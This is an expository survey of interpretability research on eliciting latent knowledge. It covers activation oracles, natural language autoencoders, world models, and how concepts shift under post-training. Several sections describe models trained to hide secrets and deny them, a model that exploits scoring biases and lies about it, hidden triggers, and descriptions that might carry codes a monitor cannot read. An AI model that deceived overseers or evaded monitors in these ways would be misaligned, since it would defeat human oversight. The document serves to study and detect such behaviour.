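In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favourite foods, sports and other attributes of 100 invented people. The oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Its accuracy was about 14% for the three open-weight models, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models may not have stored the facts firmly, since they answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

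The oracles often give wrong answers. They aren't trained to express doubt, so they usually answer even when they have little evidence. They also don't show how they reached an answer, and researchers can't inspect its parts as they can inspect the features in a list.

### Translation or plausible guesswork

A decoder could give the right answer without translating anything the examined model has worked out. If the activations preserve the input text, the decoder could reconstruct it and answer as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. It is close to what a human simulator does with camera footage, and it will look like honest translation whenever a reader of the text would be right.

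Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether earlier tests could detect this. The tests asked for simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. The trained decoder received activations for the whole text and the untrained one those for a single token, while a copy of the same model received only the text and the question:

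| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained decoder | 38% | 27% |
| Same model, text only | 64% | 68% |

They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. A model that read only the reconstruction did about as well on average as the trained decoder. The tests therefore could not have detected whether the decoder used text inversion, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

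A decoder can also answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues report that when a decoder had learned facts that the examined model had not, it attributed its own answers to that model. The experiment separates two models' knowledge of the same kinds of facts, but it doesn't test what happens when one model uses concepts the other lacks.

The results on secret words, gender and invented people are better evidence of translation, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's original knowledge contained the answers. An oracle that does better than chance on these questions must be getting information from the activations. The hidden instructions are a weaker test, since the prompt contained them in encoded form and the original model could already decode some of them. But even success on the stronger tests doesn't guarantee that the oracle translates when it could guess instead. It can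 often do the training tasks by reconstructing the text, and the task of predicting neighbouring tokens directly rewards this.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to change this incentive. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the second part. The question had to be difficult to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. This was the most effective of several changes that together raised the average score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles gave more specific answers, but they could find out only marginally more and still frequently invented details.

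Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify invented answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses, but it would not filter out a human simulator, which makes the same mistake every time.

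### Explanations that have to rebuild the activations

Natural language autoencoders combine a decoder's readable output with a sparse autoencoder's training. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the description of $h$ and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description that only restates vague generalities scores badly unless the activations contain nothing more specific. The descriptions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30–40% after an initial stage in which the models learned from summaries of text.

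This resembles the popular 2022 proposal to reward a reporter for answers that help another AI guess the predictor's activations, and ARC's objection about codes hidden in the wording applies here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective requires descriptions to be readable or related to what the activations represent. They rely instead on the initial training on summaries and a penalty for moving too far from it. The descriptions have remained readable in the systems they trained, but this doesn't rule out the kind of code ARC had in mind.

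In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore identified, at least in part, something the model was using.

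The method also helped when nobody knew what to look for. An early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

But the descriptions can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually get the theme right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The owner of the vault needs accurate details, because a real diamond and a convincing fake share the same theme.

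### What a language model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal representations it can report. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects what the model will write, now or later. For layer $\ell$, it calculates

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

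where $h_{\ell,t}$ holds the activations at token $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ holds those in the last layer at the same or a later token. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects a general tendency to mention something instead of its role in one text. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens, an older method, applies the output step directly, which works poorly in early layers.

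In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time.

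Each word in the vocabulary has a direction of this kind, and usually about 25 are meaningfully active at once. These directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but that part had most of the influence on what the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into the part these directions account for and the rest. Swapping in another concept's version of the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%, even though the rest contained about 93% of the variance.

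Other abilities bypassed this space. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When the model was asked how long the lines were, the number did appear there, and changing it changed the model's answer but not where it broke the lines.

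Variance doesn't measure knowledge, so it doesn't follow that 90% of a model's knowledge can't be put into words. The features outside this space seem to be mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it misses many concepts that take several words. And the length of the lines shows that a question can bring new information into the space.

The results matter for eliciting latent knowledge because they show that a model can act on information it cannot currently report, which a decoder that reads only the reportable part could miss. Asking the model about the information may make it reportable, but the example here, line length, has a familiar name. No comparable result shows what happens to a concept for which there are no words, and such a concept would have no direction of its own in the lens. The method also needs a network that produces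 words, and a predictor of camera footage does not.

### Models with planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues tested which methods reveal knowledge that a model uses but denies having. They trained their three kinds of model on examples that required the secret and on others that taught the model not to disclose it, then checked that the models used their secrets. For instance, the model with a secret word should consistently choose that word when asked to give hints about a word of its choice. A smaller language model acted as an auditor and had to guess the secret, with or without help from one of the methods.

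Black-box methods use only a model's input and output text. White-box methods also use its activations, and here included the logit lens and sparse autoencoder features. In ordinary conversations where a model was using its secret, most white-box methods helped the auditor. The same kind of information from a model without the secret generally did not help, so the secret-keeping models' activations contained information relevant to the secret. Lists of words from the logit lens helped more than descriptions of features, partly because a secret such as a single word is easier to recognize in a list of words.

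When the auditor's evidence came from direct questions about the secret, the best black-box methods helped more than white-box methods. They changed the context in which the model was writing, so that its training in secrecy no longer worked as intended, and raised the auditor's success above 90% for hidden instructions and gender. No single method of either kind did well on the secret word, although combining black-box methods improved the results. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain little information about the secret.

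An earlier version of the experiment had made white-box methods look better than they were. The models with secret words and genders had trained only on examples related to their secrets, which biased their activations towards the secret in every context. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as many examples of unrelated conversation. This shows how easily researchers can train knowledge into a model that is simpler to find than what a model usually learns in ordinary training.

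### A second personality that reviews the first

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a model to review its own answers. They add a small set of weights, called an adapter, which stays off while the model replies to the user. They then turn it on, and a second, "honest" personality writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail. Since the adapter is off during the reply, training it can't change how the model normally behaves.

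The training reviews came from another language model, which creates the risk of training a human simulator. As Dietz and colleagues point out, if an outsider could have written the reviews from the answers alone, the easiest strategy to learn is to simulate that outsider. They therefore had the tested model do each task twice, once under neutral instructions and once under instructions designed to encourage misbehaviour. The reviewer was given both answers and told which instructions had produced each.

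The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to exploit invented biases in a scoring system and to deny doing so. Half of the answers under review exploited such a bias:

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Original Llama, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
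| Adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on only after the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The rise from 72.2% to 96.0% is the fairest measure of what the method adds, since an outsider who had never heard of the biases still caught nearly half of the answers that exploited them. Some reviews also named the invented biases, which did not appear in the adapter's training data, so that information must have come from the model's own weights.

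However, the more accurate version keeps the adapter on for the whole text, so the model processes its answer again with altered weights instead of reading the activations that produced it. Only the version in the last row keeps the original activations, and it did worse. The better result therefore shows that the model has stored knowledge of its biases and can be trained to disclose it, but it is weaker evidence that the reviews describe what the model was computing when it answered.

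In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Dietz and colleagues estimated how much the reviews depended on surface clues. Pairing answers with the wrong instructions lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. The drop was 4.5 points for a model that was trained on another model's answers and so could not draw on memory of its own reasoning. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, which would make its influence about equal to that of surface clues. They treat this as an approximation because it assumes that both models relied on surface clues to the same extent.

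Accuracy on made-up statistics was very poor unless the training data included examples of them. A model that exploits a scoring system may represent what it is doing, but one that makes up a figure may have no internal record that the figure is false, in which case there is no knowledge for any elicitation method to recover.

### What a test of ontology mismatch would need

All of these tests plant a secret that researchers could already describe: a word, an instruction, a gender or a bias that they wrote down before training. Cywiński and colleagues also tell the auditor what kind of secret to look for, because a single guess would otherwise have almost no chance of being right. A method that succeeds has found a familiar kind of fact in a model that shares our vocabulary, but it might not find an objective nobody had imagined.

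People can know the question in advance in the vault case too, since the owner knows what to ask about the diamond. The planted answers are a problem, though, because they are already in human terms. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably have a representation of "gold" or "female" before anyone gives them a secret. In ARC's worst case, the predictor uses the relevant fact but has no simple counterpart for the concept in the question.

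Researchers could build such a case in a simulated world like the Game of Life, where they can look up the truth. They would train a predictor on sensor readings alone, with no human descriptions, and ask whether a certain object is still in a certain place. They would first have to show that the predictor's forecasts depend on this fact, including when the sensors give a false picture. They would also have to show that there is a mismatch, for example by showing that simple probes fail even when trained with correct labels for every case. They would then train a decoder only on cases that an observer of the sensors could judge, and test it on cases where such an observer is wrong.

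Researchers should also compare the decoder with one that has the same training and computing power but receives the sensor readings instead of the activations. This comparison is needed because a large decoder might recover the readings from the activations and work out the object's position itself. It would then give correct answers without translating the predictor's concepts, and it would fail on any question that only the predictor had enough computing power to answer.

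## What changed when the world model became a learned network

De Blanc, Soares and Yudkowsky wrote about agents whose world models came from a formal space of hypotheses. ARC's predictor and the language models in later experiments are trained networks. The two settings differ as follows:

| | Formal agents | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the world model is | A model with hidden states, or a weighted set of programs | The weights and activations of a network |
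| Who chose its form | Designers, who picked the space of hypotheses | Gradient descent, within an architecture and a dataset that people picked |
| What people can inspect | Every part of a model in a known format, but little they would recognize in an arbitrary program | Every weight and activation, all without labels |
| Where the goal is | In a utility function written separately | In people's ratings and a planner (the vault), or in the same weights as the knowledge (an AI assistant) |
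| What changes the ontology | New physics, or a replacement model | Further training, and perhaps the course of a conversation |
| What failure looks like | A utility function with no input, or one that refers to the wrong things | Plausible answers that are wrong where people can't check them |

Where the goal is located affects utility rebinding. AIXI-atomic has an exact utility function, which its designers could in principle rewrite after learning about nuclei. An AI assistant has no such formula, and whatever makes it give one answer instead of another is mixed up with everything else it has learned, so its developers change its behaviour by retraining it.

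### Is there a world model to translate?

If a world model is whatever a system uses to predict, every network that predicts well has one. But a translation also needs some part of the network to correspond to what people ask about. A network that predicted from thousands of unrelated rules of thumb might have no such part. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", and the best-known results for and against world models in networks use different definitions.

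The classic evidence in favour comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on records of games, which list where the players placed their discs but never show the board. Probes could still recover the state of the board from the network's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

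Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the results of probing depended on how the probe's labels described the board. The labels can record each disc's colour, or whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose a network represents the second description and, separately, whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move on Black's turn, or to the opponent on White's turn. No weighted sum of ownership and turn gives the colour, so a linear probe for "black" would fail even though the network represented the whole board. This ontology mismatch is very mild, because the translation takes only one extra step, but someone who tried only the familiar description could miss it.

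A probe also can't show that the network relies on the board when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a small sample of games with these labels, then repeated this with many different labellings. A network that relies on the board should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels for games that lead to different boards.

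Training on Othello improved the first of these scores in four of five network designs but left it at about 0.70 out of 1 for the transformer, the usual design for language models. It made all five worse at telling boards apart. The networks seemed to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to write out the board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. That grouping is enough to predict the next move, and the network doesn't have to store a board for later because it receives the full list of moves each time.

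### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

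$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network's predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them in five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. In one sample, the formula was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

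The comparison model had an advantage because the network had to infer the masses from the orbits. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so a network can predict the path without working out the mass. This might explain part of the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, describes the cause as still unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention that another group recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. That group had chosen part of the ontology in advance, much as people would with Yudkowsky's transparent prior.

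### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have learned to predict their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another state never changes, and the agent always fully observes the current state. The agent pursues goals of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action". It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible agent's.

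Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability, with

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be for a lever to open a door at most 30 times in 100 pulls, and the other for it to open the door more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. An observer can vary the number 30 and note where the agent's choice switches to learn roughly how often the lever works.

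Suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent and the true probability is 0.5. The estimate is within 0.1 of the truth with goals of up to 101 steps, and within 0.01 with goals of up to 10,001 steps. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the lever works once in 1,000 pulls, the same agent with goals of 101 steps might behave as if it never worked or as if it worked seven times in 1,000. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without learning much about an unusual way of tampering with a camera.

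Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method still worked well for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the average failure rate was low.

They suggest that such methods could help people oversee agents that know more about the world than their supervisors do. But the theorem's assumptions remove most of what makes ontology identification hard. The researcher supplies the list of states, and the agent already understands goals stated in terms of them. The agent also observes every state, so there is nothing latent to report. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random,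 which is closer to the vault example. Even then, someone who wants to ask about the diamond has to give the agent goals about the diamond itself. An agent that takes "keep the diamond safe" to mean "keep a diamond on camera" will reveal accurate probabilities about the footage.

### How the results fit together

The Othello probes test for a representation of the current state, the theorem concerns knowledge of how states change, and Vafa and colleagues test which distinctions a network uses when it learns a new task. A network can pass one test and fail another. For example, the orbit network predicts how planets will move, so it has a world model in roughly the sense Richens and colleagues use. But it fails the test of Vafa and colleagues because what it learned about motion isn't organized around forces.

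A network can therefore predict well without representing every quantity people would use to explain the same data. If it doesn't represent force, it has no latent knowledge of force to elicit. ARC excluded such cases by considering only facts that the predictor needs. The diamond's location is such a fact if it will affect a later sensor reading. If a thief has ensured that the location will never affect a reading, the predictor can leave it out, as the orbit network could leave out gravity. Even a perfect direct translator would then have no knowledge of the location to translate.

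### Human concepts in the training data

The formal agents could learn about people only through their sensors. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so there is good reason to expect it to represent the concepts that people write about. Barnett (2023) claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this had made one of MIRI's old problems much easier than MIRI expected.

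Barnett meant the problem of value identification, which is to produce an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a story in which someone wishes for their mother to be far away from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish omitted many things the person cared about, including that she survive and not be badly burned. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already fill in such omissions, so developers could describe an outcome to it or a successor, ask whether the outcome was good, and use the answer as the function's output. He stressed that MIRI had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand people, and that such a function would not make any AI care about its output.

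Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about what people want. He had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into a predictive model. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

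Soares accepted that language models can answer ethical questions but thought this missed the difficult part of specifying values. A powerful system will search for the highest-scoring outcomes, including ones unlike any that people have judged, so the function that scores outcomes must be accurate for those too. Barnett thought GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at identifying goals worth pursuing. Soares replied that ordinary people can't do this directly either. He thought pointing an AI at careful human reflection might work, but if it were pointed at a language model's imitation of that reflection, small errors could lead to very different futures.

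Another participant argued that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose that, starting from scratch, it takes 5,010 bits to describe what people value and 5,000 bits to describe what they will approve of. A model that already represents both might reduce these to 60 and 50 bits. If training favours simple goals as Solomonoff induction favours short programs, approval is about 1,000 ($2^{10}$) times as likely to be learned as the intended goal in both cases, because the difference is still 10 bits. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows why the ease of finding a concept can be the wrong thing to measure.

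A year later, Barnett still held his view but regretted his careless wording. He restated his main point as one about behaviour. Around 2015, many people on LessWrong had expected an AI to pursue its stated goal literally, with destructive results, but language models usually do what their users mean. One reviewer agreed that opinion had shifted, because people had once thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form. Another thought the discussion had made essentially no progress on explaining why experts disagree about how hard alignment is. Reviewers also reported that Yudkowsky had since added a note to the genie essay, saying it was about how much information human values contain. One of them found it hard to believe that the essay wasn't also a parable about AI.

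Barnett's argument removes part of the problem as Soares and Yudkowsky posed it. If a language model can apply the word "diamond" about as well as people do, nobody needs to define it in terms of covalent bonds. But the function he describes takes a description in words as its input, while the ideal function in an Arbital page he quotes takes a complete physical description of the universe. Translating such a description into words requires ontology identification. If someone told GPT-4 that a thief had taken the diamond and put up a picture of it, GPT-4 would easily recognize this as a bad outcome. But the vault's owner can't tell GPT-4 this, because the owner has only footage that looks fine.

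Training one network on both text and video would give it words for much of what the video shows. Those words would come mainly from people describing what they could see, so they would be least reliable for events that nobody in the training data had noticed. The modest explanation for why separately trained networks agree is also that they learn from shared records like these.

### What further training does to a concept

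De Blanc assumed that a new ontology might have no stated connection with the old one. In practice, developers usually make a new network by continuing to train an old one. They turn a base model, which has learned to predict text, into an assistant by post-training it on example conversations and people's preferences. Researchers have tested which concepts remain after this further training.

Post-training seems to leave a model's representation of truth largely intact. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in the base and post-trained models, so researchers could use the base model's direction to change the post-trained model's behaviour. The direction for refusing a request differed and transferred poorly, which makes sense because post-training is largely where a model learns what to refuse.

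A probe can also remain useful after a direction moves. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's assistant, and the other was distilled, meaning it was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of requests and −0.015 to +0.053 on another.

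If a direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups. For the distilled models, that would have been 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may have been towards a direction in which the requests hardly differed, where it would do little harm.

In de Blanc's terms, the mapping between the old and new ontologies was close to the identity map, which leaves everything where it was. This works because a successor starts from its base model's weights. Tsatsos cites work on models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour. In that work, a direction that revealed the trigger carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

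However, the probes also kept their faults in the successor models. In the same experiments, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Christiano had argued that an agent that learns a concept from experience won't lose it when its model changes. These results support him, but they also show that the learned concept may not be quite the one people intended.

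Results for feature dictionaries are less uniform. In work that Tsatsos summarizes, Kissane and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model to rebuild the activations of its successor. For Mistral-7B, this preserved 98.85% of the successor's ability to predict text, almost as much as the 99.01% preserved by an autoencoder trained on the successor itself. For Gemma v1 2B, the base model's autoencoder rebuilt the successor's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues tested other models in 2026 and found that the old features stayed relevant but were active in different patterns, which they call feature drift. A probe's overall accuracy could hide such a change, because a feature might respond to clear cases as before but respond differently to borderline ones.

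### Changes between a representation and an answer

Post-training can also change how a model uses a representation without changing the representation itself. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, on a test that included both negated and ordinary statements. Several base models still answered poorly when asked whether a statement was true, and post-training corrected their answers.

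Post-training had the opposite effect on another question, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers got worse on average and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In two models with earlier versions available, the change came from training on example conversations.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it now tended to mistake human chat messages for machine-written ones and vice versa. Its answers on chats tracked the output of a probe trained on news in the base model, which suggests that the model had learned a clue that works for news but indicates the opposite in chats. The training resembles that of a reporter, because people supplied correct answers in one domain but not in another,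 yet it produced neither honest answers nor a human simulator. Other researchers can't check this part of the study because Laubrock can't share the texts, but the tests on negated statements use public data.

Some changes need no training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as false by the end, and vice versa. Representations of general knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. The model may have changed its estimate of what is true, or the direction that represents factuality may track what counts as true in the current conversation, as it would for a character in a story. In either case, a probe that developers test on short prompts could become misleading in a long conversation.

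### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong restated the problem of a changing ontology in a form that covers both settings. He describes a model as a set of features $F$, a set of environments $E$ in which the model is roughly valid, and probabilities $Q$. A refined model covers at least the same environments and is better in some way, for instance because it predicts more accurately. A function $q$ maps each new environment $e^*$ that the old model covered to its old description. A new reward function $R^*$ fits the old one if

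$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

for all of these. The old reward splinters if several natural choices of $R^*$ disagree about other environments.

Suppose a factory robot gets a reward for every red object it puts in a bin. In training, all the red objects are smooth cubes and all the blue ones are furry eggs. Once the robot's model includes texture, "count the red objects" and "count the smooth objects" both fit the old reward, but they give different counts when a furry red cube arrives. Carbon-14 creates the same ambiguity for "carbon", which could mean any atom with six protons or only carbon-12.

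De Blanc's procedure would return a single mapping here and carry on. Armstrong wants the AI to notice the disagreement, then ask people what they meant or act more cautiously. He also shows that the AI should compare its current model with the one it had in training, not just with the previous version. If the robot leaves its training room while its model still contains only colour, "count the red objects" is the only natural reward, and it stays natural when the robot later learns about shape. A direct comparison with the training model would reveal that the training data never distinguished red objects from cubes. An agent that translates its goal a little at a time, as a scientist might, could therefore settle on counting red objects without noticing the ambiguity.

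One reader objected that Armstrong was combining two kinds of failure. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to go by colour and then misjudge a white cat, even though its model hasn't changed. Armstrong answered that similar remedies might work for both kinds. The reader agreed but thought prevention would differ. Developers could guard against mistakes like the one about the white cat by improving the system's surroundings or having it detect inputs unlike those in its training. They could make dangerous splintering less likely by building protections into the learning system itself. For networks that mostly keep their features through post-training, mistakes like the one about the white cat may well be more common than splintering.

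Armstrong admits that his definition relies on vague terms such as "simple". Without a condition like simplicity, "count the red objects except this one" would always fit the old data, and every reward would splinter. The proposal also requires an AI to have a list of its own features before it can notice that they conflict. The designer supplies this list in the factory example, but somebody would first have to find the features in a trained network.

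### What stayed the same

A camera is just as easy to fool whether a learned network or a program in AIXI predicts its footage. Training on text adds another input that can be faked, because a false report can read exactly like a true one. Similarly, a person who rates an assistant's answers can only reward what convinces them.

The network's internals still have no labels. Researchers can now record every activation and test thousands of directions in an afternoon, which nobody could do with AIXI's infinite set of programs. But a direction gets the label "harmful" from examples that a researcher chose, and those examples also cause its errors on requests that merely sound dangerous.
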